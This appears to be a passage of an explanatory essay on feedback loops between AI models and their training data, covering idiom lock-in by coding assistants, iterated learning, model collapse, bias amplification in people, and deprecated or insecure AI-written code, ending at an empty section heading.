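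The old idiom can lock in whenever the assistant decides more than one sixth of cases. If it decides a fraction a of cases and always suggests the old idiom, the new idiom's share is 60% × (1 − a). The assistant keeps suggesting the old idiom as long as this share is below 50%, which happens when a is above 1/6. If the assistant decided only 10% of cases, a new-idiom share that started at 40% would rise to 54%. The assistant would then start suggesting the new idiom, and the share would settle at 64%.

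The one-sixth figure depends on how strongly programmers prefer the new idiom. If a fraction p would choose it unaided, with p above one half, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2p). It is 37.5% when 80% of programmers prefer the new idiom, but only about 9% when 55% do. The assistant therefore needs less influence to lock in the less popular idiom when preferences are more evenly split.

Training on an accumulating corpus instead of only the latest code leaves the threshold unchanged but makes change slower. Suppose an assistant decides 10% of cases, 40% of the starting corpus uses the new idiom, and each round adds a tenth as much code as the starting corpus contained. The new idiom makes up 54% of each addition, but its share of the whole corpus takes 25 rounds to reach 50%. Until then the assistant keeps suggesting the old idiom, even though programmers choosing on their own would have favored the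 new one from the start.

Chance can also decide the outcome when the two idioms are almost equally common. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) observes that uncertainty spreads through a feedback loop, since each estimated model shapes the data for the next. If the new idiom's true share is 50.5% and the developer trains on a random sample of 1,000 files, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the old idiom will look more common. If the assistant decides half of cases, this one sampling error leads to a 30% share for the new idiom instead of 80%, and more data in later rounds will not correct it.

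### Why the reassuring theorem does not apply

Hardt's recursion is affine, which means that equal changes in the model cause equal changes in the next round of data. An assistant that suggests each idiom in proportion to its share of the training data fits this assumption, since each extra percentage point in that share adds half a point to the next round. An assistant that always suggests the more common idiom violates the assumption, because moving an idiom's training share from 40% to 49% has no effect on the next round, while moving it from 49.9% to 50.1% raises the next share from 30% to 80%. No single value of β describes both changes, and the sensitivity in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem has no finite value for this assistant.

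Hardt extends his results to some curved responses, including one in which the log-odds of an outcome, rather than its probability, are an affine function of the prediction. These extensions do not cover this example, because they still require a continuous response and the response here jumps. Programmers prefer the new idiom by 60% to 40% throughout the example, but this stable signal cannot offset the jump.

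The direction of the jump also affects whether a stable model exists. In Perdomo and colleagues' 0-and-1 example, the outcome moves against the prediction, so the response jumps across the diagonal without meeting it, and no model is stable. In the idiom example, suggestions push the outcome towards the prediction, and the response has a stable point on each side of the jump. Retraining quickly settles at one of these points, and the initial data determine which.

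Many assistants fall between the two extremes. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely continuation. At temperature 1, the model samples in proportion to its probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely option. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a choice of 60% against 40% becomes about 69% against 31%. The table shows where the new idiom's share settles if the assistant decides half of the cases and each model learns the shares in its training data exactly.

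| Starting share | Temperature 1 (in proportion) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 (always the commoner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 75% | 30% |
| 55% | 60% | 75% | 80% |

At temperature 0.5, the starting point no longer matters, but retraining exaggerates the majority preference from 60% to 75%. Lock-in returns if the assistant has more influence. If it decided 80% of cases at the same temperature, the share would settle at about 14% from a start of 40% and about 91% from a start of 55%.

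These results are explained by how steeply the assistant's suggestions respond to the training share. When the two idioms are about equally common, a one-point change in the training share changes the share of suggestions by 1/T points at temperature T. Multiplying 1/T by the fraction of cases that the assistant decides gives the effect on the next round. If that product is below 1, differences shrink and the loop has a single equilibrium. This is the one-variable version of the condition in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem. At temperature 0, the product is infinite for any assistant with influence, so the theorem cannot guarantee convergence, although an assistant with little enough influence still ends up suggesting the majority's idiom.

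### Stability without conditions on people's behaviour

Farina and Perdomo avoid these restrictions on how people respond by letting developers randomize among several models instead of choosing one. They show that developers can always reach stability this way. Their result uses regret from online learning, the study of algorithms that update as data arrive. Regret is the extra loss that a sequence of models accumulated compared with the best single model, chosen afterwards with all the data. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round falls towards zero.

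Suppose such an algorithm runs for T rounds, and the developer then deploys a uniform mixture, choosing one of the T models at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that no fixed model would beat the mixture by more than the average regret on the data the mixture produces. The proof splits any advantage another model might have into regret and chance. Each example arrives after the algorithm has chosen its current model, so the chance part averages out to zero, leaving only the regret. The proof assumes nothing about how people react, so it also holds when their reactions change abruptly at a threshold or when the model influences them strongly.

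Under the stated curvature condition, ordinary retraining is a no-regret algorithm if the developer trains on all the data gathered so far rather than only on the latest batch. In the 0-and-1 example, models retrained this way from a starting prediction of 1 predict 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. They approach 1/2, the optimal prediction, instead of swinging between the extremes.

A stable mixture of models can also be easier to find than a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, when the model's influence is strong, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method. Ordinary algorithms can find a stable mixture. Deploying many versions still takes time, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), also by Farina and Perdomo, gives a way to reach a stable mixture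 with few deployments. That would matter most for models trained on public text and code, because companies release them only a few times a year.

The same argument works when several developers influence the same data, provided each uses a no-regret algorithm. Earlier theorems required a joint limit on all the developers' influence, which became harder to meet with each additional developer. Farina and Perdomo also cover data that depend on every model deployed so far, not only the latest. Both extensions suit the corpus route, because public code reflects several companies' assistants and the habits programmers picked up from older versions.

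However, the guarantee does not prevent lock-in. Farina and Perdomo say their result rules out runaway feedback loops, by which they mean developers endlessly updating their models to chase the data. In the invented example, the developers of an assistant that always suggests the old idiom have no reason to keep updating its model. The model estimates that 30% of new code uses the new idiom, and no other estimate would fit the data better because the true share is 30%. The same holds for the outcome where the share is 80%. The theorem therefore guarantees that predictions will match the data the models helped to produce, but it does not determine which of several possible outcomes will occur.

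### A stable model need not be a good one

In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, stable and optimal models lie close together when the model's influence on the data is small, the loss is strongly curved and the loss does not change too quickly as the examples change. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that this guarantee can be too loose to be useful, by constructing a case in which retraining reliably converges to the worst possible model.

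In a version with simple numbers, the loss is θ²/2 − θz and the data follow the model, with z = 0.75θ. Starting from θ = 1, retraining gives 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and approaches 0. Substituting z into the loss gives a performative risk of −θ²/4, so every retraining raises the risk, and the limit, θ = 0, has the highest risk of any model. Each retraining moves θ closer to 0 because it fits the latest data as if they were fixed, and the developer never sees that a larger θ would have shifted the data too. Here εL/γ is 0.75, within the range where the convergence theorem holds.

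Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and cannot tell whether outsiders would find them reasonable. The data from a stable model contain no evidence that another model would do better. This is a particular problem for developers who judge a new assistant by how well it predicts recent code, because an assistant that has shaped the code will do well on that test.

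An optimal model would not necessarily serve programmers better, because performative risk also rewards making people more predictable. In the idiom example, a developer could score each outcome by how often the best single guess about the next piece of code would be wrong. When the assistant suggests in proportion, the new idiom settles at 60% and the best guess is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 30% when the old idiom locks in. The assistant that overrode most programmers' preference therefore scores better than the one that followed it. A measure of programmers' interests would have to include something outside the loop, such as what they would have chosen without suggestions or how easily others can maintain the code.

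### Which assumptions real assistants meet

The easiest assumption to defend is that a stable signal exists. Programmers still write a lot of code without accepting suggestions, and Padmakumar and He found that the phrases their essay writers typed themselves followed the same distribution with or without a model. But participants in Yakura and colleagues' study carried a chatbot's word choices into descriptions they gave without it. The basic theory doesn't account for such habits. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, its distribution map has no memory, so people in the theory respond to each model as if it were the first.

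Programmers' habits would make lock-in harder to reverse. Suppose the old idiom has locked in at 70% of new code and, after years of seeing it, only 45% of programmers would choose the new idiom unaided, down from 60%. The old idiom would then stay in the majority even if the company switched the assistant off.

An assistant's influence may not change smoothly with its training data. An autocomplete tool that shows only its best guess is close to the thresholded case, and an acceptance threshold like Cursor's adds another jump. Programmers work on files with different surrounding code, which softens these jumps somewhat. An assistant might suggest pandas in one project and Polars in another, so each library's overall share of suggestions would change more gradually than its share in any one context. The total may therefore look smooth while particular kinds of file remain locked in to one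 library.

The fraction of cases that assistants decide is also unknown. In the essay experiments, models supplied between a third and half of the text, well above one sixth. But many people would have written something similar anyway, so this doesn't show how much of the text the models decided. The fraction probably varies widely with how settled a programmer's preferences are. None of the experiments discussed so far measured it for a choice between coding idioms.

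Modern language models do not meet the curvature condition, because the loss of a large neural network has many valleys instead of a single bowl. Hardt's theorems about strong influence avoid part of this problem by working directly with predictions, but they assume that each retraining finds the best possible prediction for every context. Real training stops early, uses limited samples, and carries what the model learns in one context over to others. These differences may make the theory's predictions less exact without reversing them, though no theorem described here guarantees that.

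The two routes also differ in how closely they match the theory of retraining. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a "greedy deploy" strategy, in which the developer releases the model after every small update, and a "lazy deploy" strategy, in which the developer processes much more data before each release. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that greedy deployment works well when the model's influence is weak, while lazy deployment converges faster when that influence is stronger. Cursor's rapid cycle resembles the greedy strategy, but it rewards acceptances instead of accurate predictions, so the convergence results for prediction do not transfer directly. Pretraining on public code resembles the lazy strategy, except that the data come from many models and many years.

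A company could find out which case it is in by experiment. For a choice between two idioms, it could vary how often its assistant suggests each one to randomly chosen groups of programmers, then record how often each idiom appears in the code they keep. If an idiom's share of that code rises by half a percentage point for each extra point in its share of suggestions, the suggestions determine about half of the choices. The company would also need to measure how much its model's suggestions change with the training data, which it could do offline by training copies on corpora with different mixtures of the idioms.

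## How small biases grow when people and models learn from each other

The idiom example assumed that programmers' preferences stay fixed and that each model learns the shares in its data exactly. Real learners are less exact. When people or models see a few examples, they fill the gaps with their own expectations, which then affect what they produce for the next learner. Cognitive scientists call this process, in which each learner learns from the output of the one before, iterated learning. They first used the idea to explain how languages change, since every generation learns its language from the speech of the previous one.

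### What a chain of learners converges to

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis h a probability before any data arrive. After seeing data d, it updates that probability to the posterior:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, and the program runs the same either way. Suppose there are only two habits: using double quotes 80% of the time, or single quotes 80% of the time. Each new learner sees two pieces of quoted text from the previous learner, infers a habit from them, adopts it and writes two more pieces for the next learner. Before seeing any text, every learner gives the double-quote habit a 60% probability.

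A learner who sees double quotes twice compares 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.384 with 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016, which gives the double-quote habit a posterior of 96%. If the learner sees one of each, the evidence cancels out and the posterior stays at 60%. If the learner sees single quotes twice, the posterior falls to about 9%.

Suppose each learner samples from the posterior, so that a learner who has seen one example of each quote style adopts the double-quote habit 60% of the time. If the first learner has the single-quote habit, the chance of the double-quote habit is 29% for the second learner, 43% for the third and 51% for the fourth. If the first learner has the double-quote habit, the chances for the same three learners are 81%, 71% and 66%. Both sequences approach the prior of 60%.

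Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that this happens in general. Learners who share a prior and sample from their posteriors converge to that prior, whatever data the chain started from. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, explain the result by pointing out that the chain is a Gibbs sampler, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution. Suppose that at some step learners hold each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data they produce are then exactly as likely as a new learner would have expected, so averaging the posterior over those data gives back the prior:

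Σ p(h | d) × p(d) = p(h), summed over all possible data d

A chain that reaches the prior therefore stays there. It will reach the prior from any starting point as long as learners can move between all the hypotheses. They can do so here because each habit sometimes produces each kind of quote.

In the long run, the chain preserves nothing of its starting data. The amount of data each learner sees affects only how fast the chain approaches the prior. In the example, each step removes about 48% of the remaining distance to the prior, and it would remove 65% if learners saw one piece of text instead of two. The theorem also assumes that learners get all their evidence from the previous learner. If a programmer reads the official style guide, that assumption fails and the chain would retain some information from outside.

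### Learners who pick the likeliest answer

Suppose instead that every learner adopts whichever habit is more probable. A learner who sees the same quote style twice adopts that style. When a learner sees one of each, they adopt double quotes because the prior favours them.

A learner with the double-quote habit now passes on the single-quote habit only if it writes single quotes twice, which happens 4% of the time (0.2²). A learner with the single-quote habit passes on the double-quote habit if it writes double quotes at least once, which happens 36% of the time. Switches from single to double are therefore nine times as likely as switches from double to single, and in the long run 90% of learners use mostly double quotes, even though their prior for that habit was only 60%.

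The result would still be 90% if the prior were 51%, because the prior only has to break ties. Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths described this effect in 2007. When learners choose the most probable hypothesis, a weak shared bias can produce a strong regularity in the population, and the bias's strength may hardly matter.

Choosing the most probable hypothesis does not always exaggerate a bias. If each learner saw three pieces of text, there would be no ties, so the majority would decide and each habit would end up with half of the learners. A real 60% preference would then disappear. The outcome depends on how often the evidence leaves learners undecided. This probably happens often in programming, when the surrounding code does not settle the choice.

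### Chains of language models

Zhu and Griffiths used the theorem to estimate the expectations of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. For men's lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death. A program then drew a random age between 1 and the prediction, and they asked again with that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each kind of question, without changing the model's weights.

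In one task, GPT-4 estimated a coin's chance of landing heads from the results of ten flips. A simulated coin with the estimated chance then produced the next ten flips, and the process repeated. Each chain of estimates started from a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, but most drifted close to 0% or 100%. Zhu and Griffiths conclude that GPT-4's prior favours extreme values, as people's priors did in earlier experiments, though they had to compare the two by eye from published charts.

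A learner without any such preference would drift in the same direction. If the model repeated the share of heads it had seen, chance would move its estimate up and down until all ten flips came up heads or all ten came up tails, after which the estimate could never change. Mathematically, this copying rule acts like a very strong prior for extreme values. Similarly, a rare library can disappear from a corpus by chance even when the model samples faithfully from that corpus.

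There is only modest evidence that the chains recovered expectations GPT-4 uses elsewhere. In a task about how strongly one thing causes another, predictions based on the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's later judgements, compared with 0.85 for predictions that assumed all strengths were equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the recovered prior gave a higher correlation (0.79 against 0.72) but a slightly larger typical error. The method also assumes that GPT-4's answers behave like samples from a posterior, which is only an approximation.

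In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran longer chains with ordinary text. At each of 50 steps, a model received only the previous model's text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tested six models on 20 human-written texts, repeating each chain five times, and measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

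To find where the texts were heading, the researchers fitted a straight line between a property's value at the start and at the end of a chain:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves every text towards the same value, I / (1 − s), called an attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 6 and s is 0.4 for reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling. A text that starts at 20 would be at 6 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 after one chain and 11.6 after two, while one that starts at 5 would rise to 8 and then 9.2. Both approach 10.

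The line implied an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and toxic wording almost vanished within a few steps. Attractors were weakest when models rephrased the text and strongest when they continued it. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

The output after one step poorly predicted the output at the end of a chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 model's after one step, but much more toxic after nine. Similarly, an A/B test lasting a few weeks could miss slow drift.

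Autocomplete resembles the task with the strongest pull because both continue a text. But autocomplete suggestions follow words that a person wrote or accepted, while the models in these chains received only another model's output. The chains more closely resemble the pseudolabels in Copilot's training, which no user sees.

### Retraining as cultural transmission

In both of those experiments, the models' weights stayed the same. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, retrained models over ten generations. They fine-tuned the first model on 50,000 passages of natural text, and each model then wrote the 50,000 passages used to fine-tune the next. Every generation started from the same pretrained model so that every learner had the same prior. They ran the experiment with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, five times for each condition.

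The researchers derived five predictions from work on how languages evolve and report that all five held. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B with unfiltered output.

| Prediction | Result by generation 10 |
|---|---|
| Rare sentence patterns disappear before common ones | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its variety and the most common quarter kept 88% |
| Irregular word forms become regular | The regular share rose from 62% to 87% in English, 48% to 70% in German and 71% to 91% in Turkish |
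| Patterns that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | Context-dependent patterns lasted 4.2 generations on average and grammatical ones 8.7 |
| Sentence structure first matches meaning more closely, then less | The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 |
| Word frequencies narrow | The Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

Rare irregular verbs became regular first. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the very common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. A rare but correct idiom in code might disappear similarly, although the experiment tested only natural language.

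Guo and colleagues consider the fourth prediction critical. Under standard accounts of model collapse, quality only declines. In human experiments, however, repeated learning makes a language simpler and more regular, but the language stays useful only if people also have to communicate with it. Regularity should therefore improve the match between structure and meaning at first, until the language becomes too simple to distinguish different meanings.

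The initial rise could also have come from removing noise in the original text. To test this, the researchers started some chains from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. That rise of 0.02 is smaller than the spread between repeated runs of the main experiment, whose scores at generation 10 ranged from 0.29 to 0.33, so the control gives only weak support for this explanation.

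The filtering results are stronger. Keeping a random 70% of each generation's text made almost no difference, with a final score of 0.33. Keeping the 70% that a larger model judged most informative, consistent and easy to summarize held the score at 0.48. Even with filtering, the share of regular English forms drifted from 62% to 71%. User acceptances might act as a similar filter, because people tend to reject code that does not work. But a programmer who likes two idioms equally will not filter out the more common one.

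The fifth result is hard to interpret as narrowing. The Zipf exponent measures how quickly word frequency falls from the most common word to rarer ones. The hundredth most common word appears about 1/138 as often as the most common word with an exponent of 1.07, and about 1/44 as often with 0.82. A lower exponent therefore means the model uses its words more evenly, which usually indicates more variety. Some rare words may still have disappeared, but the exponent alone does not show this.

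### When people learn from a model

In a feedback loop with real users, the users learn too. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. Interacting with a biased AI system made people more biased, and the effect was significantly larger than when they interacted with other people. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. The paper attributes the larger effect to AI systems' tendency to amplify biases in their training data and to differences in how people perceive AI systems and other people.

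An example with invented numbers shows how the two could combine. Suppose people looking at photographs of ambiguous faces call 55% of them angry, when the correct share is 50%. A model that is trained on these labels and always gives the most likely answer calls all of the faces angry, just as the photo classifier labelled everyone a nurse. If people then adopt the model's answer in 20% of cases, they call 64% of the faces angry (0.8 × 55% + 20%).

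If people took advice from other people instead, the share would stay at 55%, because the advisers have the same slight bias. If people trusted the model more than they would trust a person, and adopted its answer in 40% of cases, the share would reach 73%. The gap would also widen if the bias became a habit. If the group came to call 64% of the faces angry even when judging alone, another round of taking the model's advice in a fifth of cases would raise the share to 71%. Glickman and Sharot describe such a snowball effect, in which small errors of judgement grow into much larger ones.

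The same willingness to follow a model would let an accurate one reduce people's bias. If the model had learned from correct labels and called half the faces angry, people who adopted its answer in a fifth of cases would call 54% of faces angry instead of 55%. This correction is much smaller than the earlier nine-point increase because the accurate model is only five points from where people started, while the exaggerating one was 45 points away.

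It is unclear how far these experiments carry over to everyday use. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) object in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that much of the laboratory evidence comes from artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, that don't resemble how people use chatbots. A choice between two labels also makes it easy to exaggerate a bias, whereas in longer writing many weak influences compete and the user can rewrite the result.

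People and models may also start with different preferences. In the quotation-mark example, suppose people's prior for the double-quote habit is 60%, the model's is 30%, and the two take turns learning from each other by sampling. The chance of having the habit settles at about 49% for a person and about 40% for the model. The loop therefore moves each away from its own prior and towards the other's.

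Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, studied a related question using artificial languages. Participants learned made-up words for sets of coloured shapes, then played a game in which one player named a picture and the other had to find it among several. Fifteen pairs of people played together, and another 15 participants played with Llama 3 70B, which they believed was a person. The researchers compared the resulting languages with those from games between two models.

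Pairs of people, pairs of models, and mixed pairs all developed words that let them communicate reliably in the games. The languages models developed with each other were less varied and more often used one word for different meanings. When a person played with a model, the language was more like those people developed together. Strong human preferences can outweigh a model's when the two communicate directly and need to understand each other. Autocomplete puts less pressure on a model to adapt, because a user can accept a phrase that is merely good enough.

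Each pair in that experiment played one session, and nobody retrained the model on the result. None of the experiments described here passes writing or code back and forth between people and models over several generations. An experiment that did could test directly whether people's preferences limit the model's or are gradually replaced by them.

### How trust could lock in a belief

Qiu and colleagues model a population in which many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number, such as the effect of a policy. At each step, every person takes a new, noisy measurement. The AI combines everyone's estimates and broadcasts the result, and each person combines the broadcast with their own measurements. Every estimate comes with a stated level of confidence. The AI multiplies people's stated confidence by a factor λ1 before using it, and people multiply the AI's by λ2. A factor below 1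 means partial trust.

The trouble is that people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimates. They count the same evidence twice and become more confident, and the AI then learns from this inflated confidence. With N − 1 people, each round trip multiplies the echoed confidence by

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

If this number is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while people's real evidence grows only in proportion to the number of measurements they take. With 100 people and both factors at 0.2, the number is 4, and ten round trips multiply the echo by about a million. New measurements then have little effect, and the group stays close to its early, noisy estimates.

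Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since with 100 people both factors need only be above 0.1. They add that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. This matters because if the AI averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ2 > 1. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's estimate more than their own measurements.

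The theorem also guarantees only that the locked-in estimate differs from the truth, and the difference could be small. If the early errors of 100 people were independent, averaging would cancel most of them. Lock-in would do more damage if everyone started with a similar mistake, or if the truth changed later and the group could no longer update its estimate.

The researchers then simulated the process with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played members of the public, each with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played a trusted authority that saw all their opinions and broadcast a summary. The four topics included falling populations and whether public debate in the United States has become stupider. Over successive rounds, opinions on every topic converged near one end of the researchers' scoring scale.

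The simulations show that the process can happen in ordinary language, but they are weak evidence about people. Every agent was a copy of one small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, so the opinions may have moved towards that model's own attractors, much as texts did in Perez and colleagues' chains. Qiu and colleagues also told the agents how much to trust the authority. The agents received no new evidence during the simulation, whereas in the formal model new evidence keeps the group close to the truth.

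### Falling diversity in ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year through a separate website. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their diversity score is 0 when all the concepts are the same and close to 1 when two randomly chosen concepts are usually unrelated. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

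Diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes when the website switched to a new version of a model, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three switches with enough data. Results on other measures were less consistent, and one showed the opposite change at the last GPT-3.5 update.

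A change in who used the website could produce the same pattern. The site was free, so a new version might attract people who wanted it for one particular task. To check this, the researchers followed the heaviest 1% of users and controlled for each person's identity, language, and time on the site. Diversity fell as the number of past updates rose on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, it just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07). New arrivals therefore probably don't explain the whole pattern, but the evidence that existing users changed is weak.

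A change in what people used the site for is harder to rule out. Some used it to run their own software for free, sending the same template repeatedly. The researchers removed 97,809 such conversations, about 12% of the total. With these conversations included, both the decline over time and the changes at the switches looked stronger. Automated prompts don't reflect anybody's beliefs, so the measure evidently depends on how people use the site as well as on their ideas. The filter looked only for prompts with the same opening, so any similar use it missed could have contributed to the results.

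Users may also have divided their tasks between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest this could explain part of the difference between the trends, though they doubt it explains why moral and political concepts diverged. GPT-4 data were also missing for four months, from July to November, and nobody has explained the gap. Users who returned afterwards may have had different purposes from earlier users.

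Even if the drops were real and the same people caused them, they would not demonstrate the full feedback loop. A new version can differ in how long its answers are, what it refuses to discuss and which tasks it does well, and any of these differences could change what people ask about, whether or not the company trained it on earlier conversations. WildChat also does not record what OpenAI trained each version on, so it can't show whether a new version learned from changes that an earlier one had caused. Nor does a narrower range of questions establish that a person's beliefs have become fixed, since the person might have learned what the chatbot is good for.

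Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and recommend randomized experiments. A company could train one version of an assistant on recent users' conversations or accepted suggestions, and an otherwise identical version on the same amount of data collected before those users had the assistant. It could then assign users to the two versions at random. If the first version narrowed what people wrote more than the second did, the recent users' data would be the cause, because changes in who signed up or what they used the service for would affect both groups equally.

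## How old APIs, insecure code and invented packages spread

Feedback loops can also spread mistakes, which are easier to study than preferences because researchers can check them against facts. Assistants sometimes suggest calls to functions that a library has since replaced, code with security flaws, or packages that do not exist. Installing a non-existent package fails immediately, but an outdated call may keep working for years, and insecure code can pass every test and go unnoticed until somebody attacks it. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more likely it is to reach a public repository and then a later model's training data.

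### Old calls to changed libraries

A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions it offers to other programs. Maintainers usually deprecate a function, or advise programmers to stop using it, before they remove it. PyTorch, a machine learning library, deprecated `torch.gels` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A model trained on public code from those years could suggest any of the three.

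Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often language models use deprecated functions when completing code. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, and found 28,125 pieces of public code that used one or the other. They deleted the line containing the call and everything after it, then had seven models write the next line. When a model used either function from the pair, it used the deprecated one 25 to 38% of the time.

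The surrounding code strongly affected which function the models chose. They chose the deprecated function 70 to 90% of the time where the original author had used it, but only 9 to 18% of the time where the author had used the replacement. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the test set, about a third of which was outdated code. Most completions used neither function. For CodeLlama, one of the better models, the deprecated function appeared in about 8% of all completions.

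Wang and colleagues did not vary only the context. Because the code was public, the models may have memorized some of it and reproduced what its author wrote. If they relied on memory, context would affect them less in a new, private project.

A rough calculation shows how common deprecated calls could become at such rates if assistants wrote most of a project. Suppose each new function has the previous one as its context, and the programmer accepts whichever of the two calls the model chooses. CodeLlama switches to the replacement in 13.1% of completions in outdated code, and back to the deprecated function in 12.1% of completions in up-to-date code. The deprecated share would settle at 12.1 / (12.1 + 13.1), or 48%, compared with 32% in the code that Wang and colleagues collected. It would settle at 55% with GPT-3.5's rates and at 29% with those of CodeGen-350m, the smallest model. Warnings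 and code review would lower these figures in practice, but even a modest rate of switching back would keep the deprecated function from disappearing.

The models chose deprecated PyTorch functions roughly 50 to 70% of the time, but deprecated NumPy functions less than 20% of the time. PyTorch had moved many functions to a new location without changing how programmers use them, so the surrounding code offers few clues about which name is current.

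Old calls also persist without any help from models. McDonnell and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that programmers eventually update only 22% of outdated calls. Many old calls are correct because the project deliberately uses an old version of the library. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined about 70,000 files that list the packages a project requires, and found that many projects specify versions well behind the latest release. The right call depends on the version, but a model's training data mixes code written for all of them.

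Cipollone and colleagues then tested newer models on three libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They compared stable functions, which had stayed the same in every version covered, with evolving ones, which maintainers had added, removed or changed. Without access to tools, the models did tasks that included filling in a missing call and recalling a function's parameters. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4, and the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9. The gap was smaller for newer generations of models, but it remained largest for the most recent releases of each library.

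These scores count correct answers, so they aren't comparable with the 25 to 38% for older models. But one result suggests improvement on the narrower problem of deprecated functions. When the newer models chose the wrong function, they almost never chose one that belonged only to another version of the library. Version errors were more common when the models had to list a function's parameters from memory, with generally 6 to 14% of their answers coming from another version.

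### Insecure code that works

Insecure code may run without any sign of a problem, whereas deprecated functions often trigger a warning. Liu and colleagues describe a GitHub Copilot commit containing code that ran a system command through the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If user input reached that line, an attacker could add their own commands. A later commit, also written with Copilot's help, removed the risk.

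Liu and colleagues studied commits credited to five assistants in 6,299 repositories. They ran static analysers, which inspect code without running it, on each changed file before and after the commit. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, and 22.7% of the tracked issues were still in the latest version of the repository.

About 89% of these issues were "code smells", such as needless complexity, which make code harder to maintain but not necessarily unsafe, so the figures are weak evidence about security flaws alone. Newer commits raise the survival rate because people had less time to fix them. The method also misses flawed lines that a programmer copied into another file. The study has no matching set of human commits, so it can't show whether the assistants did worse than people would have.

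Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for files whose comments credited an AI tool, most often ChatGPT, and analysed 7,703 of them. They found no recognized type of weakness in 87.9% of the files. The rate of weaknesses was 16 to 19% in Python, about 9% in JavaScript and 3 to 7% in TypeScript. This study also lacks a human comparison, and the tools it covers are now more than two years old.

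Rates from laboratory tests can be much higher. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of AI-written programs for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. Such tasks give a model many more chances to make a dangerous mistake than much ordinary code does. Experiments with programmers have had mixed results on whether assistants make people's code less secure. Schreiber and Tippe cite one by Perry and colleagues in which people with an assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it, and one by Sandoval and colleagues in which people with an assistant did better.

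If vulnerable code nearby makes vulnerable suggestions more likely, one flaw could lead to others in the same project. Neither repository study can test this, because both examined finished code and did not vary what the model saw. The closest evidence is that outdated code affects which function a model chooses. That effect may not carry over to vulnerabilities, since a model can learn that a flaw is bad wherever it appears, while an old function is sometimes the right choice. A direct test would give a model the same task in two versions of a file, one with a vulnerable function and one with that function repaired, and compare the suggestions.

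Acceptance labels offer little protection against these flaws, because a programmer who doesn't notice one will keep the suggestion. The flaw counts against the model only if something else catches it, such as a reviewer, a security scanner, or a judge model that checks for it.

### Packages that do not exist

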